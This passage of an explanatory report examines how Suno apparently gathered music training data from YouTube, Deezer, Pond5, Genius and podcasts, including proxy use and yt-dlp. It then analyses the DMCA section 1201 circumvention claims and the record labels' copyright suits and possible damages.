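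A German case connects YouTube to particular versions of Suno. GEMA sued over songs written by its members, and according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*, neither side disputed that Suno had trained on works taken from YouTube. The outputs in evidence came from v3.5 and v4, which Suno released in May and November 2024. The Munich court found that the model had memorised the songs and could reproduce them from simple prompts. CMS's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker* notes that the case concerned six works and that the judgment is not yet final. The case shows that some of the YouTube audio reached models that the public could use, but six songs are too few to establish that Suno used all 266,041 hours.

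There is no comparable evidence for Deezer, Pond5, IMSLP, Freesound or MuseScore. Suno did not mention them in its answer to the labels, but this means little because the labels' downloading claim was about YouTube. Suno told 404 Media only that it had trained on "publicly available music files" from third-party websites. For Jamendo, the matching size supports the claim that Suno had a copy of the Barcelona dataset, but does not show what Suno did with it.

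Even so, Suno probably trained at least one model on most of these sources. 404 Media's *AI music generator Suno admits it was trained on essentially all music* quotes a 2024 court filing in which Suno described training on "as many [recordings] as can be located". Given that approach, Suno had little reason to collect 12,287 hours from Deezer, organise them into a dataset and then not train on them. Determining which released versions were trained on this data would require Suno's training records.

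Press coverage often missed these distinctions. The headline of Paste's *Suno hack reveals millions of songs from YouTube, Genius, and Deezer* (2026) adds that those songs "were used to train its AI model", although Genius has no songs. TechRadar's *Suno trained its AI on millions of songs from YouTube Music* makes the same claim about Deezer and calls the 2,013,545 clips "tracks". Mixmag's summary says Suno trained on all two million clips. The reports were right that Suno had trained on music from YouTube, which is supported mainly by the company's admissions in court. They had less evidence that it had trained on every clip.

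MusicRadar wrote that the data "suggests" Suno trained its vocal models on a cappella (vocals-only) versions of songs, while 404 Media had reported only that the code searched YouTube for them. Engadget was more careful, writing in its headline that the code "reportedly details how the company scraped millions of songs" without claiming which of them Suno had used for training.

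## How the recordings were collected

To build its training data, Suno had to choose sources, fetch the audio, remove anything that wasn't music and attach text such as tags and lyrics. The published extracts from the code touch on all of these steps, but very unevenly, with the most detail on YouTube and podcasts. For Deezer, Pond5 and Genius, they give the amount of audio, but Music Business Worldwide notes that 404 Media could not tell from the files exactly how Suno had obtained it.

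### Finding songs on YouTube

The extracts do not show how Suno chose its two million YouTube Music clips. A program can follow links from artists to albums to songs, or work through a list someone else has made. Such lists are easy to find. Three of the datasets that Alex Reisner described in *The Atlantic* consist of links to songs on YouTube or Spotify, and developers download the audio themselves. Nothing published so far connects Suno to any of these datasets.

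404 Media described code in the leaked files that appeared to search YouTube for a cappella versions of songs. Judging by the search terms, the aim was probably to collect isolated vocals. The number of recordings Suno found this way is unknown.

With isolated vocals, a developer doesn't need software to extract the voice from a finished mix. Such software tends to leave traces of drums or guitar in the voice and to remove some of the voice along with the instruments. A studio vocal track has neither problem, so speech-recognition software makes fewer mistakes with it and the developer can match each written word to the sound more accurately. The model also gets clean examples of breaths and consonants.

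A developer with both the a cappella version and the full song can also train a better separation program and run it on millions of other songs, or train a model to write accompaniment for a voice. Suno could have wanted the recordings for any of these purposes.

A YouTube search for "acapella" returns some official studio vocals, some choirs or vocal groups, and many fan uploads made with separation software. Those uploads have the flaws that a developer would be trying to avoid. Suno would have had to sort the results before they were much use.

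### Bright Data's proxies

Every request to a website carries the IP address of the computer that sent it. Large sites count the requests from each address and, when there are too many, slow the responses, block the address or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. They do this partly because heavy traffic costs money and can degrade the service for other users. An address that fetches thousands of songs an hour is also probably being used to copy the catalogue with a program that doesn't play the advertisements.

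If a site allowed one download every ten seconds from each IP address, a computer using one address would need 233 days to fetch 2,013,545 clips. With 100 addresses, the job would take less than two and a half days.

A proxy is a computer that forwards a customer's requests to a website, which receives the proxy's address instead of the customer's. Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells access to large networks of proxies. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the Californian label's suit against both companies, describes how these networks rotate addresses to avoid limits and bans. Some addresses belong to data centres and others to homes. Home addresses are harder for a site to block because doing so may shut out real listeners.

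According to 404 Media, the code "suggested" that Suno was using Bright Data proxies to collect songs from YouTube. This fits with Suno's admission that it used yt-dlp, which can send its traffic through a proxy. yt-dlp would have downloaded the files while the proxies spread the requests over many IP addresses. Bright Data's *Training Data for AI Models*, a guide for developers, offers customers a way to "overcome the limitations of tools like yt-dlp", including rate limits and bot detection.

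Suno does not appear to have confirmed the use of proxies. In its answer to the labels' second suit, as summarised in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), Suno again admits using yt-dlp and denies that this was unlawful. The extracts do not show how many of the clips passed through Bright Data, or whether Suno also bought Bright Data's more powerful tools for getting past CAPTCHAs.

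Bright Data's published rules seem to prohibit this kind of work. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* bans collecting data behind a login and any "use of streaming related domains (videos, music or images streaming)", but its *Ethical Guidelines Explained* bans such use only "without proper rights".

Bright Data sells the service that its own policy appears to forbid. Its *Media Data API* describes a product for downloading video or audio from YouTube and three other sites, and lists building training datasets among the common uses. Its *Web-scale video and media data extraction for multimodal AI* advertises more than 2.3 billion videos extracted and promises extraction "without getting blocked". Customers must request access to the media product and go through an identity check.

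Bright Data may bar ordinary customers from streaming sites and make exceptions for those it has vetted. Checking a customer's identity does little to protect songwriters if that customer has no right to copy their songs. Bright Data's current rules may also differ from those in force in 2023 and 2024, so it isn't clear that Suno broke its supplier's terms.

Bright Data responded to the lawsuits with a general statement, published in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by ‘Blurred Lines’ lawyer Richard Busch*. The company said that it "provides access to publicly available information on the open internet" and that such access was "legally recognized and well established". In the quoted statement, it did not say whether Suno was a customer. Bright Data won cases against Meta and X in 2024, but the Meta ruling and the X ruling that Gerencia cites depended largely on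 the platforms' terms of service. Gerencia argues, correctly, that gathering public information that nobody has copyright in is very different from making playable copies of songs.

The publisher Round Hill Music was the first to sue Bright Data along with Suno, on 17 August 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* reports that, according to the complaint, Bright Data's role was not publicly known before 404 Media's article. Gerencia did the same two weeks later. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026) reports that both plaintiffs dropped Bright Data from their cases on 19 October without giving a reason, though they can still sue it again. Two days later, their lawyer filed a suit for the publisher Reservoir that describes Bright Data's tools at length but names only Suno as a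 defendant.

Universal and Sony have not named Bright Data either. However, the *First Amended Complaint* (UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment, 2026), filed six weeks after the leak, includes ten unidentified defendants who may have helped Suno with "compiling, scraping, and/or copying" recordings. The labels could therefore try to add a supplier later.

These lawsuits add little independent evidence about the proxies. Gerencia relies on 404 Media's article for its claim that Suno used the proxies on YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius, but the article connected them only with YouTube. The complaint also alleges, "upon information and belief", that Suno bypassed logins and subscription barriers on YouTube and Deezer. Plaintiffs use that phrase for claims they think are true but do not know first-hand.

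### Podcasts

Suno's method for choosing podcasts is clearer. It used PodcastIndex, a free online directory, to identify about 420,000 shows that each had at least five half-hour episodes. According to 404 Media, it then "sought to download" roughly a million hours. The two figures agree:

420,000 shows × 5 episodes × 0.5 hours = 1,050,000 hours

Many podcasts have dozens or hundreds of episodes, so a program that took everything would have collected far more. The match suggests that Suno planned to take about five episodes from each show. Such a limit would be a sensible way to get as many different voices as possible, because extra hours of the same presenter teach a model very little about how other people sound.

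The plan was realistic. At 128 kilobits per second, a common quality for podcasts, a million hours takes up about 58 terabytes, which a start-up could afford to store. Podcasts are also easy to download. Publishers list their episodes in an RSS feed, a public file that links directly to the audio, so Suno would rarely have needed a login. The episodes are still under copyright, but they match the phrase "accessible on the open Internet" better than anything else in the leak.

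It is unclear how far Suno got with scraping podcasts. The opening of 404 Media's article lists them among the material Suno scraped, but a more detailed passage describes only an attempt. The list of finished datasets has no podcast entry, so it is safer to say only that Suno tried. A million hours of podcasts would have been more than two and a half times the length of all nine datasets combined.

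### Filtering and labelling

The only evidence for filtering is the comment that non-music "will be filtered out". This describes a plan, and the extracts do not include the method. Developers usually run a classifier, a small model that estimates whether each stretch of audio contains music, speech or noise, and discard whatever scores too low for music. A strict filter removes interviews and spoken introductions but can also remove unaccompanied rap, which sounds a lot like speech.

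Such a filter would have removed nearly all of the podcasts, so Suno must have wanted them for something else, perhaps a speech model like Bark or a separate stage of training on voices.

Suno told 404 Media that it trained on music files "and related metadata accessible on third-party websites", so at least some of the labels came from other websites. The name ytm_tagged also suggests this. Suno may have added more labels with its own tagging software, but the extracts do not show that it did.

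A spokesperson also said that Suno does not use artist names as a category of training metadata. The statement is in the present tense, so it may not describe what Suno did when the code was written. If it was already true in 2023, Suno must have removed or ignored the names, since a song's page on YouTube Music always shows the artist.

The lyrics probably came mostly from Genius. Suno had to match each text to the right recording, presumably by title and artist, and avoid live versions and covers with different words. Genius marks the parts of a song with labels such as "Chorus" in square brackets, and Suno's users can put the same labels in their own lyrics. This is only weak evidence that Suno trained on text from Genius, because other lyrics sites use the same kind of labels.

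### Possible routes into Deezer, Pond5 and Genius

Suno could have obtained the audio in these three datasets in several ways, and each would have left different traces in its records.

| Route | Login or payment | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Free previews | Neither | Most files have the service's preview length, or contain a spoken watermark |
| Full songs through an account | Login, and often payment | Full-length files; account details or decryption code among the scripts |
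| Copies on another site | Depends on that site | Addresses from YouTube or another host stored with the files |
| A dataset that someone else compiled | Depends on how they got it | File names and track numbers that match the dataset |
| A licence | Payment, with permission | A contract, invoices or a delivery from the owner |

Free previews are the easiest explanation for the Deezer recordings. Deezer has a public interface that lets programs look up tracks and, for most songs, returns a link to a 30-second MP3 that plays without an account. Filling the 12,287 hours would take about 1.47 million previews. At one request per track and the stated limit of 50 requests every five seconds, a single computer could have looked up that many tracks in about 41 hours. The interface also gives the tempo of many tracks and the genre of many albums, which would have given Suno some of the labels it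 needed.

Full songs would have taken more effort. Deezer sends them encrypted to logged-in listeners, so Suno would have needed accounts and a program to decrypt the files. Such programs circulate online. Deezer has offered a free tier with advertisements in many countries, which still requires an account, so Music Business Worldwide slightly overstates the barrier when it says Deezer requires payment.

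The argument against previews is that a model cannot learn how a whole song develops from half a minute of music. This mattered less at the time because v3, which Suno released in March 2024, could make songs of no more than two minutes, according to the labels' amended complaint. Suno also had plenty of complete songs from YouTube. Previews therefore seem more likely than full songs, though a list of the file lengths would be much better evidence.

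How Suno got the tracks from Pond5 is harder to explain. Pond5 lets visitors listen to tracks before buying them, and its standard licences are meant for people who want music in a film, advertisement or other production. Suno is very unlikely to have bought the tracks individually, because even at $10 each, a million would have cost $10 million, a large sum for a company that was just starting out.

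Suno probably collected Pond5's free previews. A bulk licence is also plausible, since Pond5's owner, Shutterstock, has sold training data to other AI developers, and such a deal would fit a Suno co-founder's early description of the company's data as partly "proprietary". But if Suno had paid for Pond5's music, it would have had good reason to mention this when the leak came out, and it instead said that it had trained on publicly available files. Stock libraries often put a spoken watermark over their previews, so anyone with access to the dataset could test whether Suno used them by listening to a few dozen files.

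The audio in genius_hq could have come through the Apple Music player that MusicRadar mentions. People without a subscription can hear short excerpts there, and at 30 seconds each, 17,615 hours would be about 2.1 million excerpts. A simpler possibility is that Suno followed the links many Genius pages have to the song on YouTube. Suno already had a program for downloading from YouTube.

### Suno's statement about paywalls

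In August 2024 Suno told the court that it had collected its training data while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Reservoir's complaint alleges the opposite, according to *Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data* (Rijo, 2026). Suno's statement can now be checked against the leak service by service, but for some services the answer depends on collection routes that are still unknown.

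The statement is accurate about paywalls and passwords on YouTube, where anyone can play most songs without an account. Reservoir asserts that YouTube, like Spotify and Apple Music, requires "some form of account registration, subscription, or other access credentials", which is wrong for most songs on YouTube.

The phrase "and the like" is harder to interpret. A paywall keeps out people who haven't paid, while a request limit restricts how much anyone can download. Suno's use of proxies is consistent with the statement if Suno meant only barriers that control who may listen, but not if it meant any barrier against copying, because proxies are used in this kind of work mainly to get past request limits. The labels say YouTube's rolling cipher is also a barrier against copying. A judge reading the sentence in 2024 would have been unlikely to guess that Suno had been spreading its downloads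 across a network of proxy addresses.

For Deezer and Pond5, the statement is true if Suno took only previews. It would be false if Suno took full songs from Deezer, even through paid subscriptions. Suno could argue that it had respected the paywall by paying, but the same sentence described the files as "accessible on the open Internet", and songs that require an account are not. Both companies charge for access, which is a good reason to ask Suno how it got the files but doesn't prove that the statement was false.

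Suno would not have needed a password to collect the lyrics from Genius, and the audio raises the same question as the service it came from. Freesound is a small exception among the free sources because visitors must log in to download the original files. A free account is enough, and logging in with one's own account does not bypass the password. Suno could also have used the previews, which require no login.

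The records that would settle these questions may come out in court. Reservoir is asking for a full accounting of Suno's training data and scraping, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). For Deezer, the file lengths alone would probably settle the question.

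## Whether taking audio from YouTube broke the law on circumvention

Suno has admitted it downloaded audio from YouTube with yt-dlp. The labels say this broke section 1201 of US copyright law regardless of what Suno later did with the files. Section 1201 bans bypassing certain technical protections on copyrighted works, and Suno says the ban doesn't cover what it did. In 2026 judges let this claim go ahead against both Suno and its rival Udio, but no court has decided whether either company broke the law. That depends largely on what counts as "access" to a song that anyone can play for free.

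### How YouTube delivers a song

Every song on YouTube has one address for its page, which appears in the browser, and another for its media file, which listeners never see. In their amended complaint, UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment allege that YouTube protects the file's address with a "rolling cipher" that changes periodically.

In general terms, when someone opens the page, YouTube sends a scrambled code and a small program. The browser runs the program to turn the scrambled code into a correct one, called the signature, and sends the signature back. YouTube's server then starts sending the audio. Suppose the page supplies "7F3KQ2" and the current program reverses the characters, then drops the first. The browser would send back "QK3F7". YouTube's next version of the program might swap certain characters instead, and the old method would then give a wrong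 answer.

YouTube sends the program to every visitor, so it is not secret. The cipher scrambles part of the file's address but not the sound, although the labels describe the address as "encrypted". Subscription video services usually encrypt the film itself and give the keys only to approved players.

yt-dlp, the successor to an older program called youtube-dl, requests the page much as a browser does. It uses YouTube's program to work out the signature, then saves the whole file instead of playing it. When a change by YouTube breaks this, volunteers update yt-dlp. The user ends up with a permanent copy, which the labels say YouTube's terms of service forbid. YouTube lets paying subscribers download songs, but only with heavy restrictions on what they can do with them.

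### What section 1201 bans

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section treats access controls, which limit who can reach a work, differently from copy controls.

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing it | Banned | Not banned |
| Making or selling tools to bypass it | Banned | Banned |

A password on a subscription site is a typical access control. A typical copy control lets the owner of a digital tape play it but not copy it. If someone bypasses a copy control to make a copy, the copyright owner can still sue for infringement, and the person who made the copy can argue fair use.

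Congress chose not to ban bypassing copy controls, according to the *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025), which Suno and the company behind Udio filed in another case about YouTube downloads. Record companies and other media businesses had lobbied for a ban on bypassing any protection against infringement. Technology groups objected that some copying is lawful, and Congress compromised. The brief cites a 1998 US Copyright Office summary that explained the omission as a way to preserve fair use, so this part of Suno's account is well supported.

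The labels argue that fair use is no defence to circumventing access controls. "The violation lies in the circumvention, not the reason for it," they told the court in October 2025, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Labels fire back at Suno’s attempt to dismiss YouTube stream-ripping claims*. Suno and Uncharted Labs acknowledge that courts have read the law this way, but cite a 2004 appeals court decision that suggests otherwise. If the labels are right, Suno could win the copyright claims on fair use and still have to pay damages for how it obtained the files.

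Suno's lawyers called the new claim a "gambit" to get around fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide. The timing gives this some support, though the labels' motive doesn't affect whether the claim is correct. The labels first tried to add the claim in September 2025, weeks after the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The court in that case had found the training itself to be fair use, according to 6AM Group's *Suno Fires Back Against Major Labels’ Proposed Amended Complaint*, so the settlement showed how much the method of obtaining data could cost a developer.

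### Access control or copy control

Suno's argument runs as follows:

1. Section 1201 bans the act of bypassing a measure only if that measure controls access to a work.
2. Having access to a song means being able to hear it.
3. Anyone with a browser can hear the labels' songs on YouTube without paying or entering a password.
4. The cipher therefore keeps nobody from the songs and only makes them harder to save.
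5. A measure that only hinders saving is a copy control, and bypassing it is legal.

Earlier notices from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body for US record companies, help Suno's case because they described YouTube's measure as protection against "unauthorized copying/downloading". Suno and Uncharted Labs also cite *Hattler v. Ashton*, a 2017 case in which a federal court in California dismissed a section 1201 claim over downloads from a platform that already streamed the works.

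The labels reject Suno's definition of access. RIAA's *Appellee’s Response to Brief of Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs* (2025) gives the fullest version of their case. It argues that the law covers a measure that "controls" access, even if the measure is too weak to "prevent" it. Under the statutory definition, a measure counts if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. On YouTube, the browser has to work out the signature before any sound arrives. In the RIAA's view, this limits the public to streaming with advertisements, on YouTube's terms.

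The RIAA adds that one measure can control both access and copying. If so, its notices are less damaging, because a measure that blocks downloads may also control access. The RIAA also notes that Suno's examples of copy controls all concern someone who already has a copy, such as a tape or a downloaded e-book. The cipher applies earlier, when the browser requests the file.

The RIAA also argues that a stream is only a performance, while someone who downloads the file gets access to the work itself. This is less convincing, because copyright law treats a file as a copy of a work, and a listener's browser has to receive the audio data to play it. The labels have a stronger argument in the statutory definition, which is about the process required to gain access.

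Suno's best reply is that if the cipher is an access control, a teacher or documentary maker who downloads a YouTube clip for a lawful purpose may be liable too. The RIAA answers that Congress provided specific exemptions and lets the Copyright Office add more every three years. New exemptions can help teachers and film-makers, but they would come too late for the downloads Suno made in 2023 and 2024.

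### Yout and the appeals court

Suno and the RIAA filed those briefs in a case that began in 2020. Yout, a website that lets people save YouTube videos, sued the RIAA after the trade body's notices led Google to remove many of Yout's links from its search results. Yout asked the court to declare its service legal. A federal court in Connecticut ruled against Yout in 2022, and Yout appealed (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers*).

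The Connecticut judge reasoned that Yout changed the address used to request a video, "causing an end user to access content that is otherwise unavailable". Techdirt's *There Are All Sorts Of Problems With Ruling That YouTube Ripping Tool* (2022) quotes this passage and calls it ridiculous to treat modifying a web address as circumvention. That objection is reasonable if someone edits an address by hand, but less persuasive if a program must first calculate a changing signature.

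The appeals court heard arguments on 5 February 2024, when one judge spoke of "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Its decision would bind the New York court hearing the Udio case, but not the Massachusetts court hearing the Suno case.

The decision might also leave open whether the cipher controls access or copying. The labels accuse Yout mainly of supplying a tool, and the ban on tools covers both kinds of control, so the judges could rule against Yout without answering that question. The answer matters for Suno because it used a tool but didn't distribute one.

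Yout has also pointed to a July 2025 ruling involving NewsBreak, a news aggregator whose bots had stripped the paywall code from a newspaper's pages. According to Van der Sar, the judge found no circumvention because the newspaper's server had voluntarily sent the full article along with that code. Yout says YouTube does the same by sending audio to anyone who requests it. The comparison is imperfect because YouTube's server sends the file only after receiving a correct signature, while the newspaper's server had already sent the text.

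### The rulings in the AI cases

The law on circumvention does not cover web pages guarded only by a request to stay away, according to a December 2025 decision in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring its websites' robots.txt files, which ask automated programs not to visit certain pages. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December, in a ruling that Barry Sookman analyses at length. Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. A program could reach the pages just by ignoring the request. Three days later, Stein refused to let Ziff Davis try again with more detailed allegations.

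The rolling cipher is a technical barrier, because a program that ignores it gets no audio. YouTube's terms of service are closer to robots.txt. They may forbid downloading, but on Stein's reasoning breaking them isn't circumvention. The labels' claim therefore depends on the cipher or some other technical barrier.

Courts have been more willing to let claims about the cipher proceed. Chambers and Partners' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* lists *Cordova v. Huneault*, decided in California on 23 January 2026, among the rulings that accepted such allegations without finally deciding the issue. The court said it did not matter that the public could watch the videos. In *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law*, McCarthy (2026) criticises the decision as a sign that the DMCA is displacing ordinary copyright law for public content.

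On 15 April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled in the Udio case, where he had to decide only whether the labels' allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. The labels compared the cipher to the encryption on DVDs, which courts have treated as an access control even though anyone can watch a disc in a licensed player. Udio said the two technologies worked differently. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026) held that the complaint did not explain YouTube's system well enough to settle the point. He let the claim continue and said Udio could renew its argument once there was evidence.

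Four months later, on 18 August, the judge in Suno's case examined the question in much more depth and allowed the labels to add the circumvention claim (Saylor, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*). He noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court above him had interpreted this part of the law, so he drew on other courts' decisions.

Suno relied on *Lexmark*, a 2004 case. Lexmark's printers checked whether a toner cartridge was genuine, and the company said this check controlled access to its printer software. The appeals court disagreed because anyone who bought a printer could read the software from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Suno argued that YouTube similarly left access to its audio open by streaming it for free.

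Saylor answered that *Lexmark* applies only if people can reach the work without encountering the protection. He thought it reasonable to infer that YouTube's own player has to get through the cipher to play a song. In that case, a listener in a browser also encounters the protection, and the player gets past it for them.

Saylor also rejected Suno's argument that the DVD cases were different. In *Disney v. VidAngel*, a company had used outside software to decrypt discs it had bought, and an appeals court held that buying a disc did not give it permission to decrypt it. Suno said DVD encryption blocked access, while YouTube lets everyone in. Saylor wrote that, by that logic, the encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

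On 20 August, Saylor refused to dismiss the circumvention claim in a proposed class action against Suno by the country musician Tony Justice and other independent artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists’ proposed class action against Suno*. He adopted the reasoning from his earlier order in the labels' case, as Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* explains. The decision therefore extends the claim to more copyright owners but adds little to the legal argument.

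The judges made all of these rulings before they had evidence about how the cipher works. Saylor's reasoning weakens Suno's argument that free streaming settles the circumvention question, but it depends on an inference about YouTube's player that Suno can still try to disprove.

### Key or lockpick

Saylor also left open whether yt-dlp "circumvents" the cipher at all. He wrote that the program might use an issued key, bypass the cipher altogether or fall into "a gray area in between".

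The distinction comes from a 2004 case in which a company used someone else's password to enter a competitor's website. The court found no circumvention because the company had gone through the password system in the normal way, only without permission. In *VidAngel*, by contrast, only licensed players had the keys to the discs, and the defendant used other software to get around that restriction.

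yt-dlp has something in common with both. Like the borrowed password, it gives YouTube's server the correct answer, which it works out using the program that YouTube supplied. Like VidAngel's software, it does a job that the copyright owners wanted only an approved player to do. But DVD makers gave their keys to selected manufacturers, while YouTube sends its program to any visitor. Even the RIAA, drawing on Yout's own description, says that YouTube streams to any browser or other software that can run the program.

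This may be Suno's best defence. It would work even if the cipher is an access control, and Saylor has already accepted the principle behind it. The labels can reply that the cipher exists to stop people from obtaining files by imitating the player. Since yt-dlp's code is public, experts on both sides should be able to agree on most of what it does. They are more likely to disagree about whether YouTube "issued" the key to software like yt-dlp.

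YouTube could help answer that, but it isn't a party to the Yout case and had not filed a brief there by late November 2025. In its September answer, Suno said it did not know enough to respond to allegations about what YouTube intended its technology to do. The RIAA says YouTube's intention is irrelevant because the legal test is how a measure works in ordinary use.

Other developers have an interest in the outcome. Apple has told a federal court in California that YouTube creators suing it over scraped videos are relying on the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

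### Suno's admissions and the leak

Suno made its first admission to the labels in May 2025, more than a year before the leak, when it replied to a written question about how it had acquired its training data. Music Business Worldwide points out that this reply named both youtube-dl and yt-dlp, while the formal answer of 1 September 2026 named only yt-dlp. Suno repeated the admission in the second suit on 20 October, according to PayAuthors. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training* reports that Udio had admitted in April to using yt-dlp for some of its training data.

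According to the labels' amended complaint, the International Confederation of Music Publishers gave *Billboard* evidence of Suno's scraping in September 2025, ten months before the leak. In its answer to the complaint, Suno admits only that *Billboard*'s article mentions "private datasets".

The admissions therefore already established that Suno took audio from YouTube and which tool it used. The leak gives an idea of how much Suno downloaded, which the admissions don't, and identifies YouTube Music as a source. These details matter most to copyright owners outside the labels' case, who cannot search Suno's training data, while the labels can ask for the original records.

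The reports about Bright Data's proxies could give the labels another argument, one that does not depend on the cipher. The amended complaint also covers "any other technological measures YouTube may have implemented", and the RIAA says courts have treated CAPTCHAs as access controls. The labels could make this argument if Suno's records showed that it used software to defeat CAPTCHAs on YouTube, but nothing in the published extracts shows Suno solving CAPTCHAs. Spreading requests over many addresses to stay under a limit is harder to call circumvention, because each request may go through the normal process.

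If Suno decrypted full songs from Deezer, that could be a bigger problem for it than taking audio from YouTube, because it could hardly argue that anyone with a browser had access to those songs. Taking free previews would not raise this problem.

### What the claim could cost

A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of the actual loss. The leaked count of YouTube Music clips gives a hypothetical maximum:

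2,013,545 clips × $2,500 = $5,033,862,500

At the maximum award for every clip, the total would be about $5 billion, close to Suno's June valuation of $5.4 billion. At the minimum of $200 per clip, it would be about $403 million. Both totals are hypothetical and assume that each clip represents one proven act of circumvention and that every owner sues in time and wins. The clip count could also be too low, because it may leave out the tagged YouTube dataset.

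The labels' own cases involve far fewer recordings. At $2,500 each, the 560 recordings in the first suit would bring $1.4 million, and the 60,202 in the second would bring about $150.5 million. Copyright damages can reach $150,000 a work, or $84 million for the first suit alone. If the labels win on both claims, circumvention would therefore bring them much less than copyright, but it could become their main source of damages if Suno wins on fair use.

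In 2019, the jury in *VidAngel* also awarded much less for circumvention than for copyright infringement. For each of 819 titles, it awarded $1,250 for circumvention and $75,000 for infringement, or about $1 million and $61 million in total.

Class actions make a large total somewhat more realistic, because one case can cover thousands of owners who would never sue on their own. The time limit for suing, which Suno has pleaded as a defence, could reduce the total. Owners generally have three years to sue, and some of Suno's code appears to date from 2023, but many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the violation or should have discovered it.

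Suno also argues that the labels have no right to bring the circumvention claim. Only a "person injured" by a violation can sue under section 1201, and federal courts also require a real injury. Suno does not explain in its answer why the labels fail these tests. It could argue that the cipher belongs to YouTube, or that downloading did not harm the labels if the later use was fair. The labels say the downloading made mass infringement possible. If a court accepted that as their only injury, a fair use ruling for Suno could undermine the circumvention claim, even though fair use is not a direct defence to it.

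## The record labels' copyright suits and the fair use defence

The labels' main claim is that Suno infringed their copyrights by copying recordings to train its models. Suno argues that this copying was fair use. Judge Saylor wrote that a ruling on that defence "will likely resolve the predominant issue in this case", according to Music Business Worldwide.

### From 560 recordings to 60,202

The labels named 560 recordings in their first suit and planned to add more in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

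The labels had tens of millions of files to identify, too many to check by ear, so they turned to Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings by audio fingerprinting. Methods vary, but typically the software cuts a recording into short slices and finds the strongest frequencies in each. The pattern of these peaks over time is the fingerprint, which the software compares with a database of fingerprints from known recordings. Compressing a file or changing its volume leaves most of the pattern intact, so a YouTube copy still matches the original. A cover version usually doesn't, because the notes fall at slightly different times. Suno therefore can't attribute a match to cover versions, the explanation it gave for "Johnny B. Goode".

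The labels proposed using Audible Magic for the search in January 2025, but the scan did not start until 3 November and ended on 2 January 2026. In a brief of 4 June, Suno (2026) blamed the labels for the delay, saying they had asked for live access to its systems and wanted to identify their competitors' recordings. The labels dropped the second request in October 2025, so the results cover only Universal and Sony.

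On 21 May 2026 the labels asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case, out of the "millions" they say the data contains. They had spent some of the previous four months checking which recordings were registered with the US Copyright Office, so they probably picked those with the best registration records. An owner who registers too late cannot claim statutory damages, which a court may award without proof of actual loss.

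Suno objected that the labels would have to prove they owned each recording. Artists made the recordings, and the labels hold the rights through contracts that may be decades old. The labels suggested deciding fair use before ownership. Suno replied that the court would then be ruling on works the labels might not own, and that the right course was a separate suit.

Saylor refused the request on 18 August, citing "obvious consequences of complexity and delay". He considered a second suit the lesser of two unappealing options, according to *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The Udio litigation had also led to a second suit, over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

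The labels filed their second suit against Suno on 18 September, over 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add. Ownership problems could explain the difference. Nine Sony affiliates joined as plaintiffs, perhaps because they hold the rights to some of the recordings.

### A request to pause the second suit

Suno told the court in June that a separate suit was the proper course. On 30 October, six weeks after the labels filed one, Suno asked Saylor to pause the new suit until he had ruled on fair use in the first. It argued that the two cases share the same claims, facts and defences, and PayAuthors notes that Saylor had mentioned a possible pause in August. He does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December 2026.

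A pause would save Suno the cost of investigating 60,202 recordings, but it would also make the outcome of the first case more important. A party that has fully argued an issue and lost usually can't reopen it against the same opponent. If Suno loses on fair use in the first case, which covers 560 recordings, it may have to face the much larger suit without its main defence. If the labels lose on that issue, they may be unable to contest the defence in the larger suit.

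The first case has slipped a good deal. In December 2025 the deadline for dispositive motions, which ask the judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial, was 14 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025). Saylor's order of 30 October 2026 sets these dates:

- 20 November 2026: fact discovery on the circumvention claim closes.
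- 28 January 2027: initial expert reports are due.
- 22 June 2027: dispositive motions are due.

Each side will need time to answer the other's motion, so the court is unlikely to rule on fair use before autumn 2027. An appeal could take another year or more.

### What the labels could win

Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, so training five models on the same song does not multiply the award by five. The law sets a range for each work, and the court or jury chooses a figure within it.

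| Amount per work | First suit (560) | Second suit (60,202) |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $112,000 | $12.0 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
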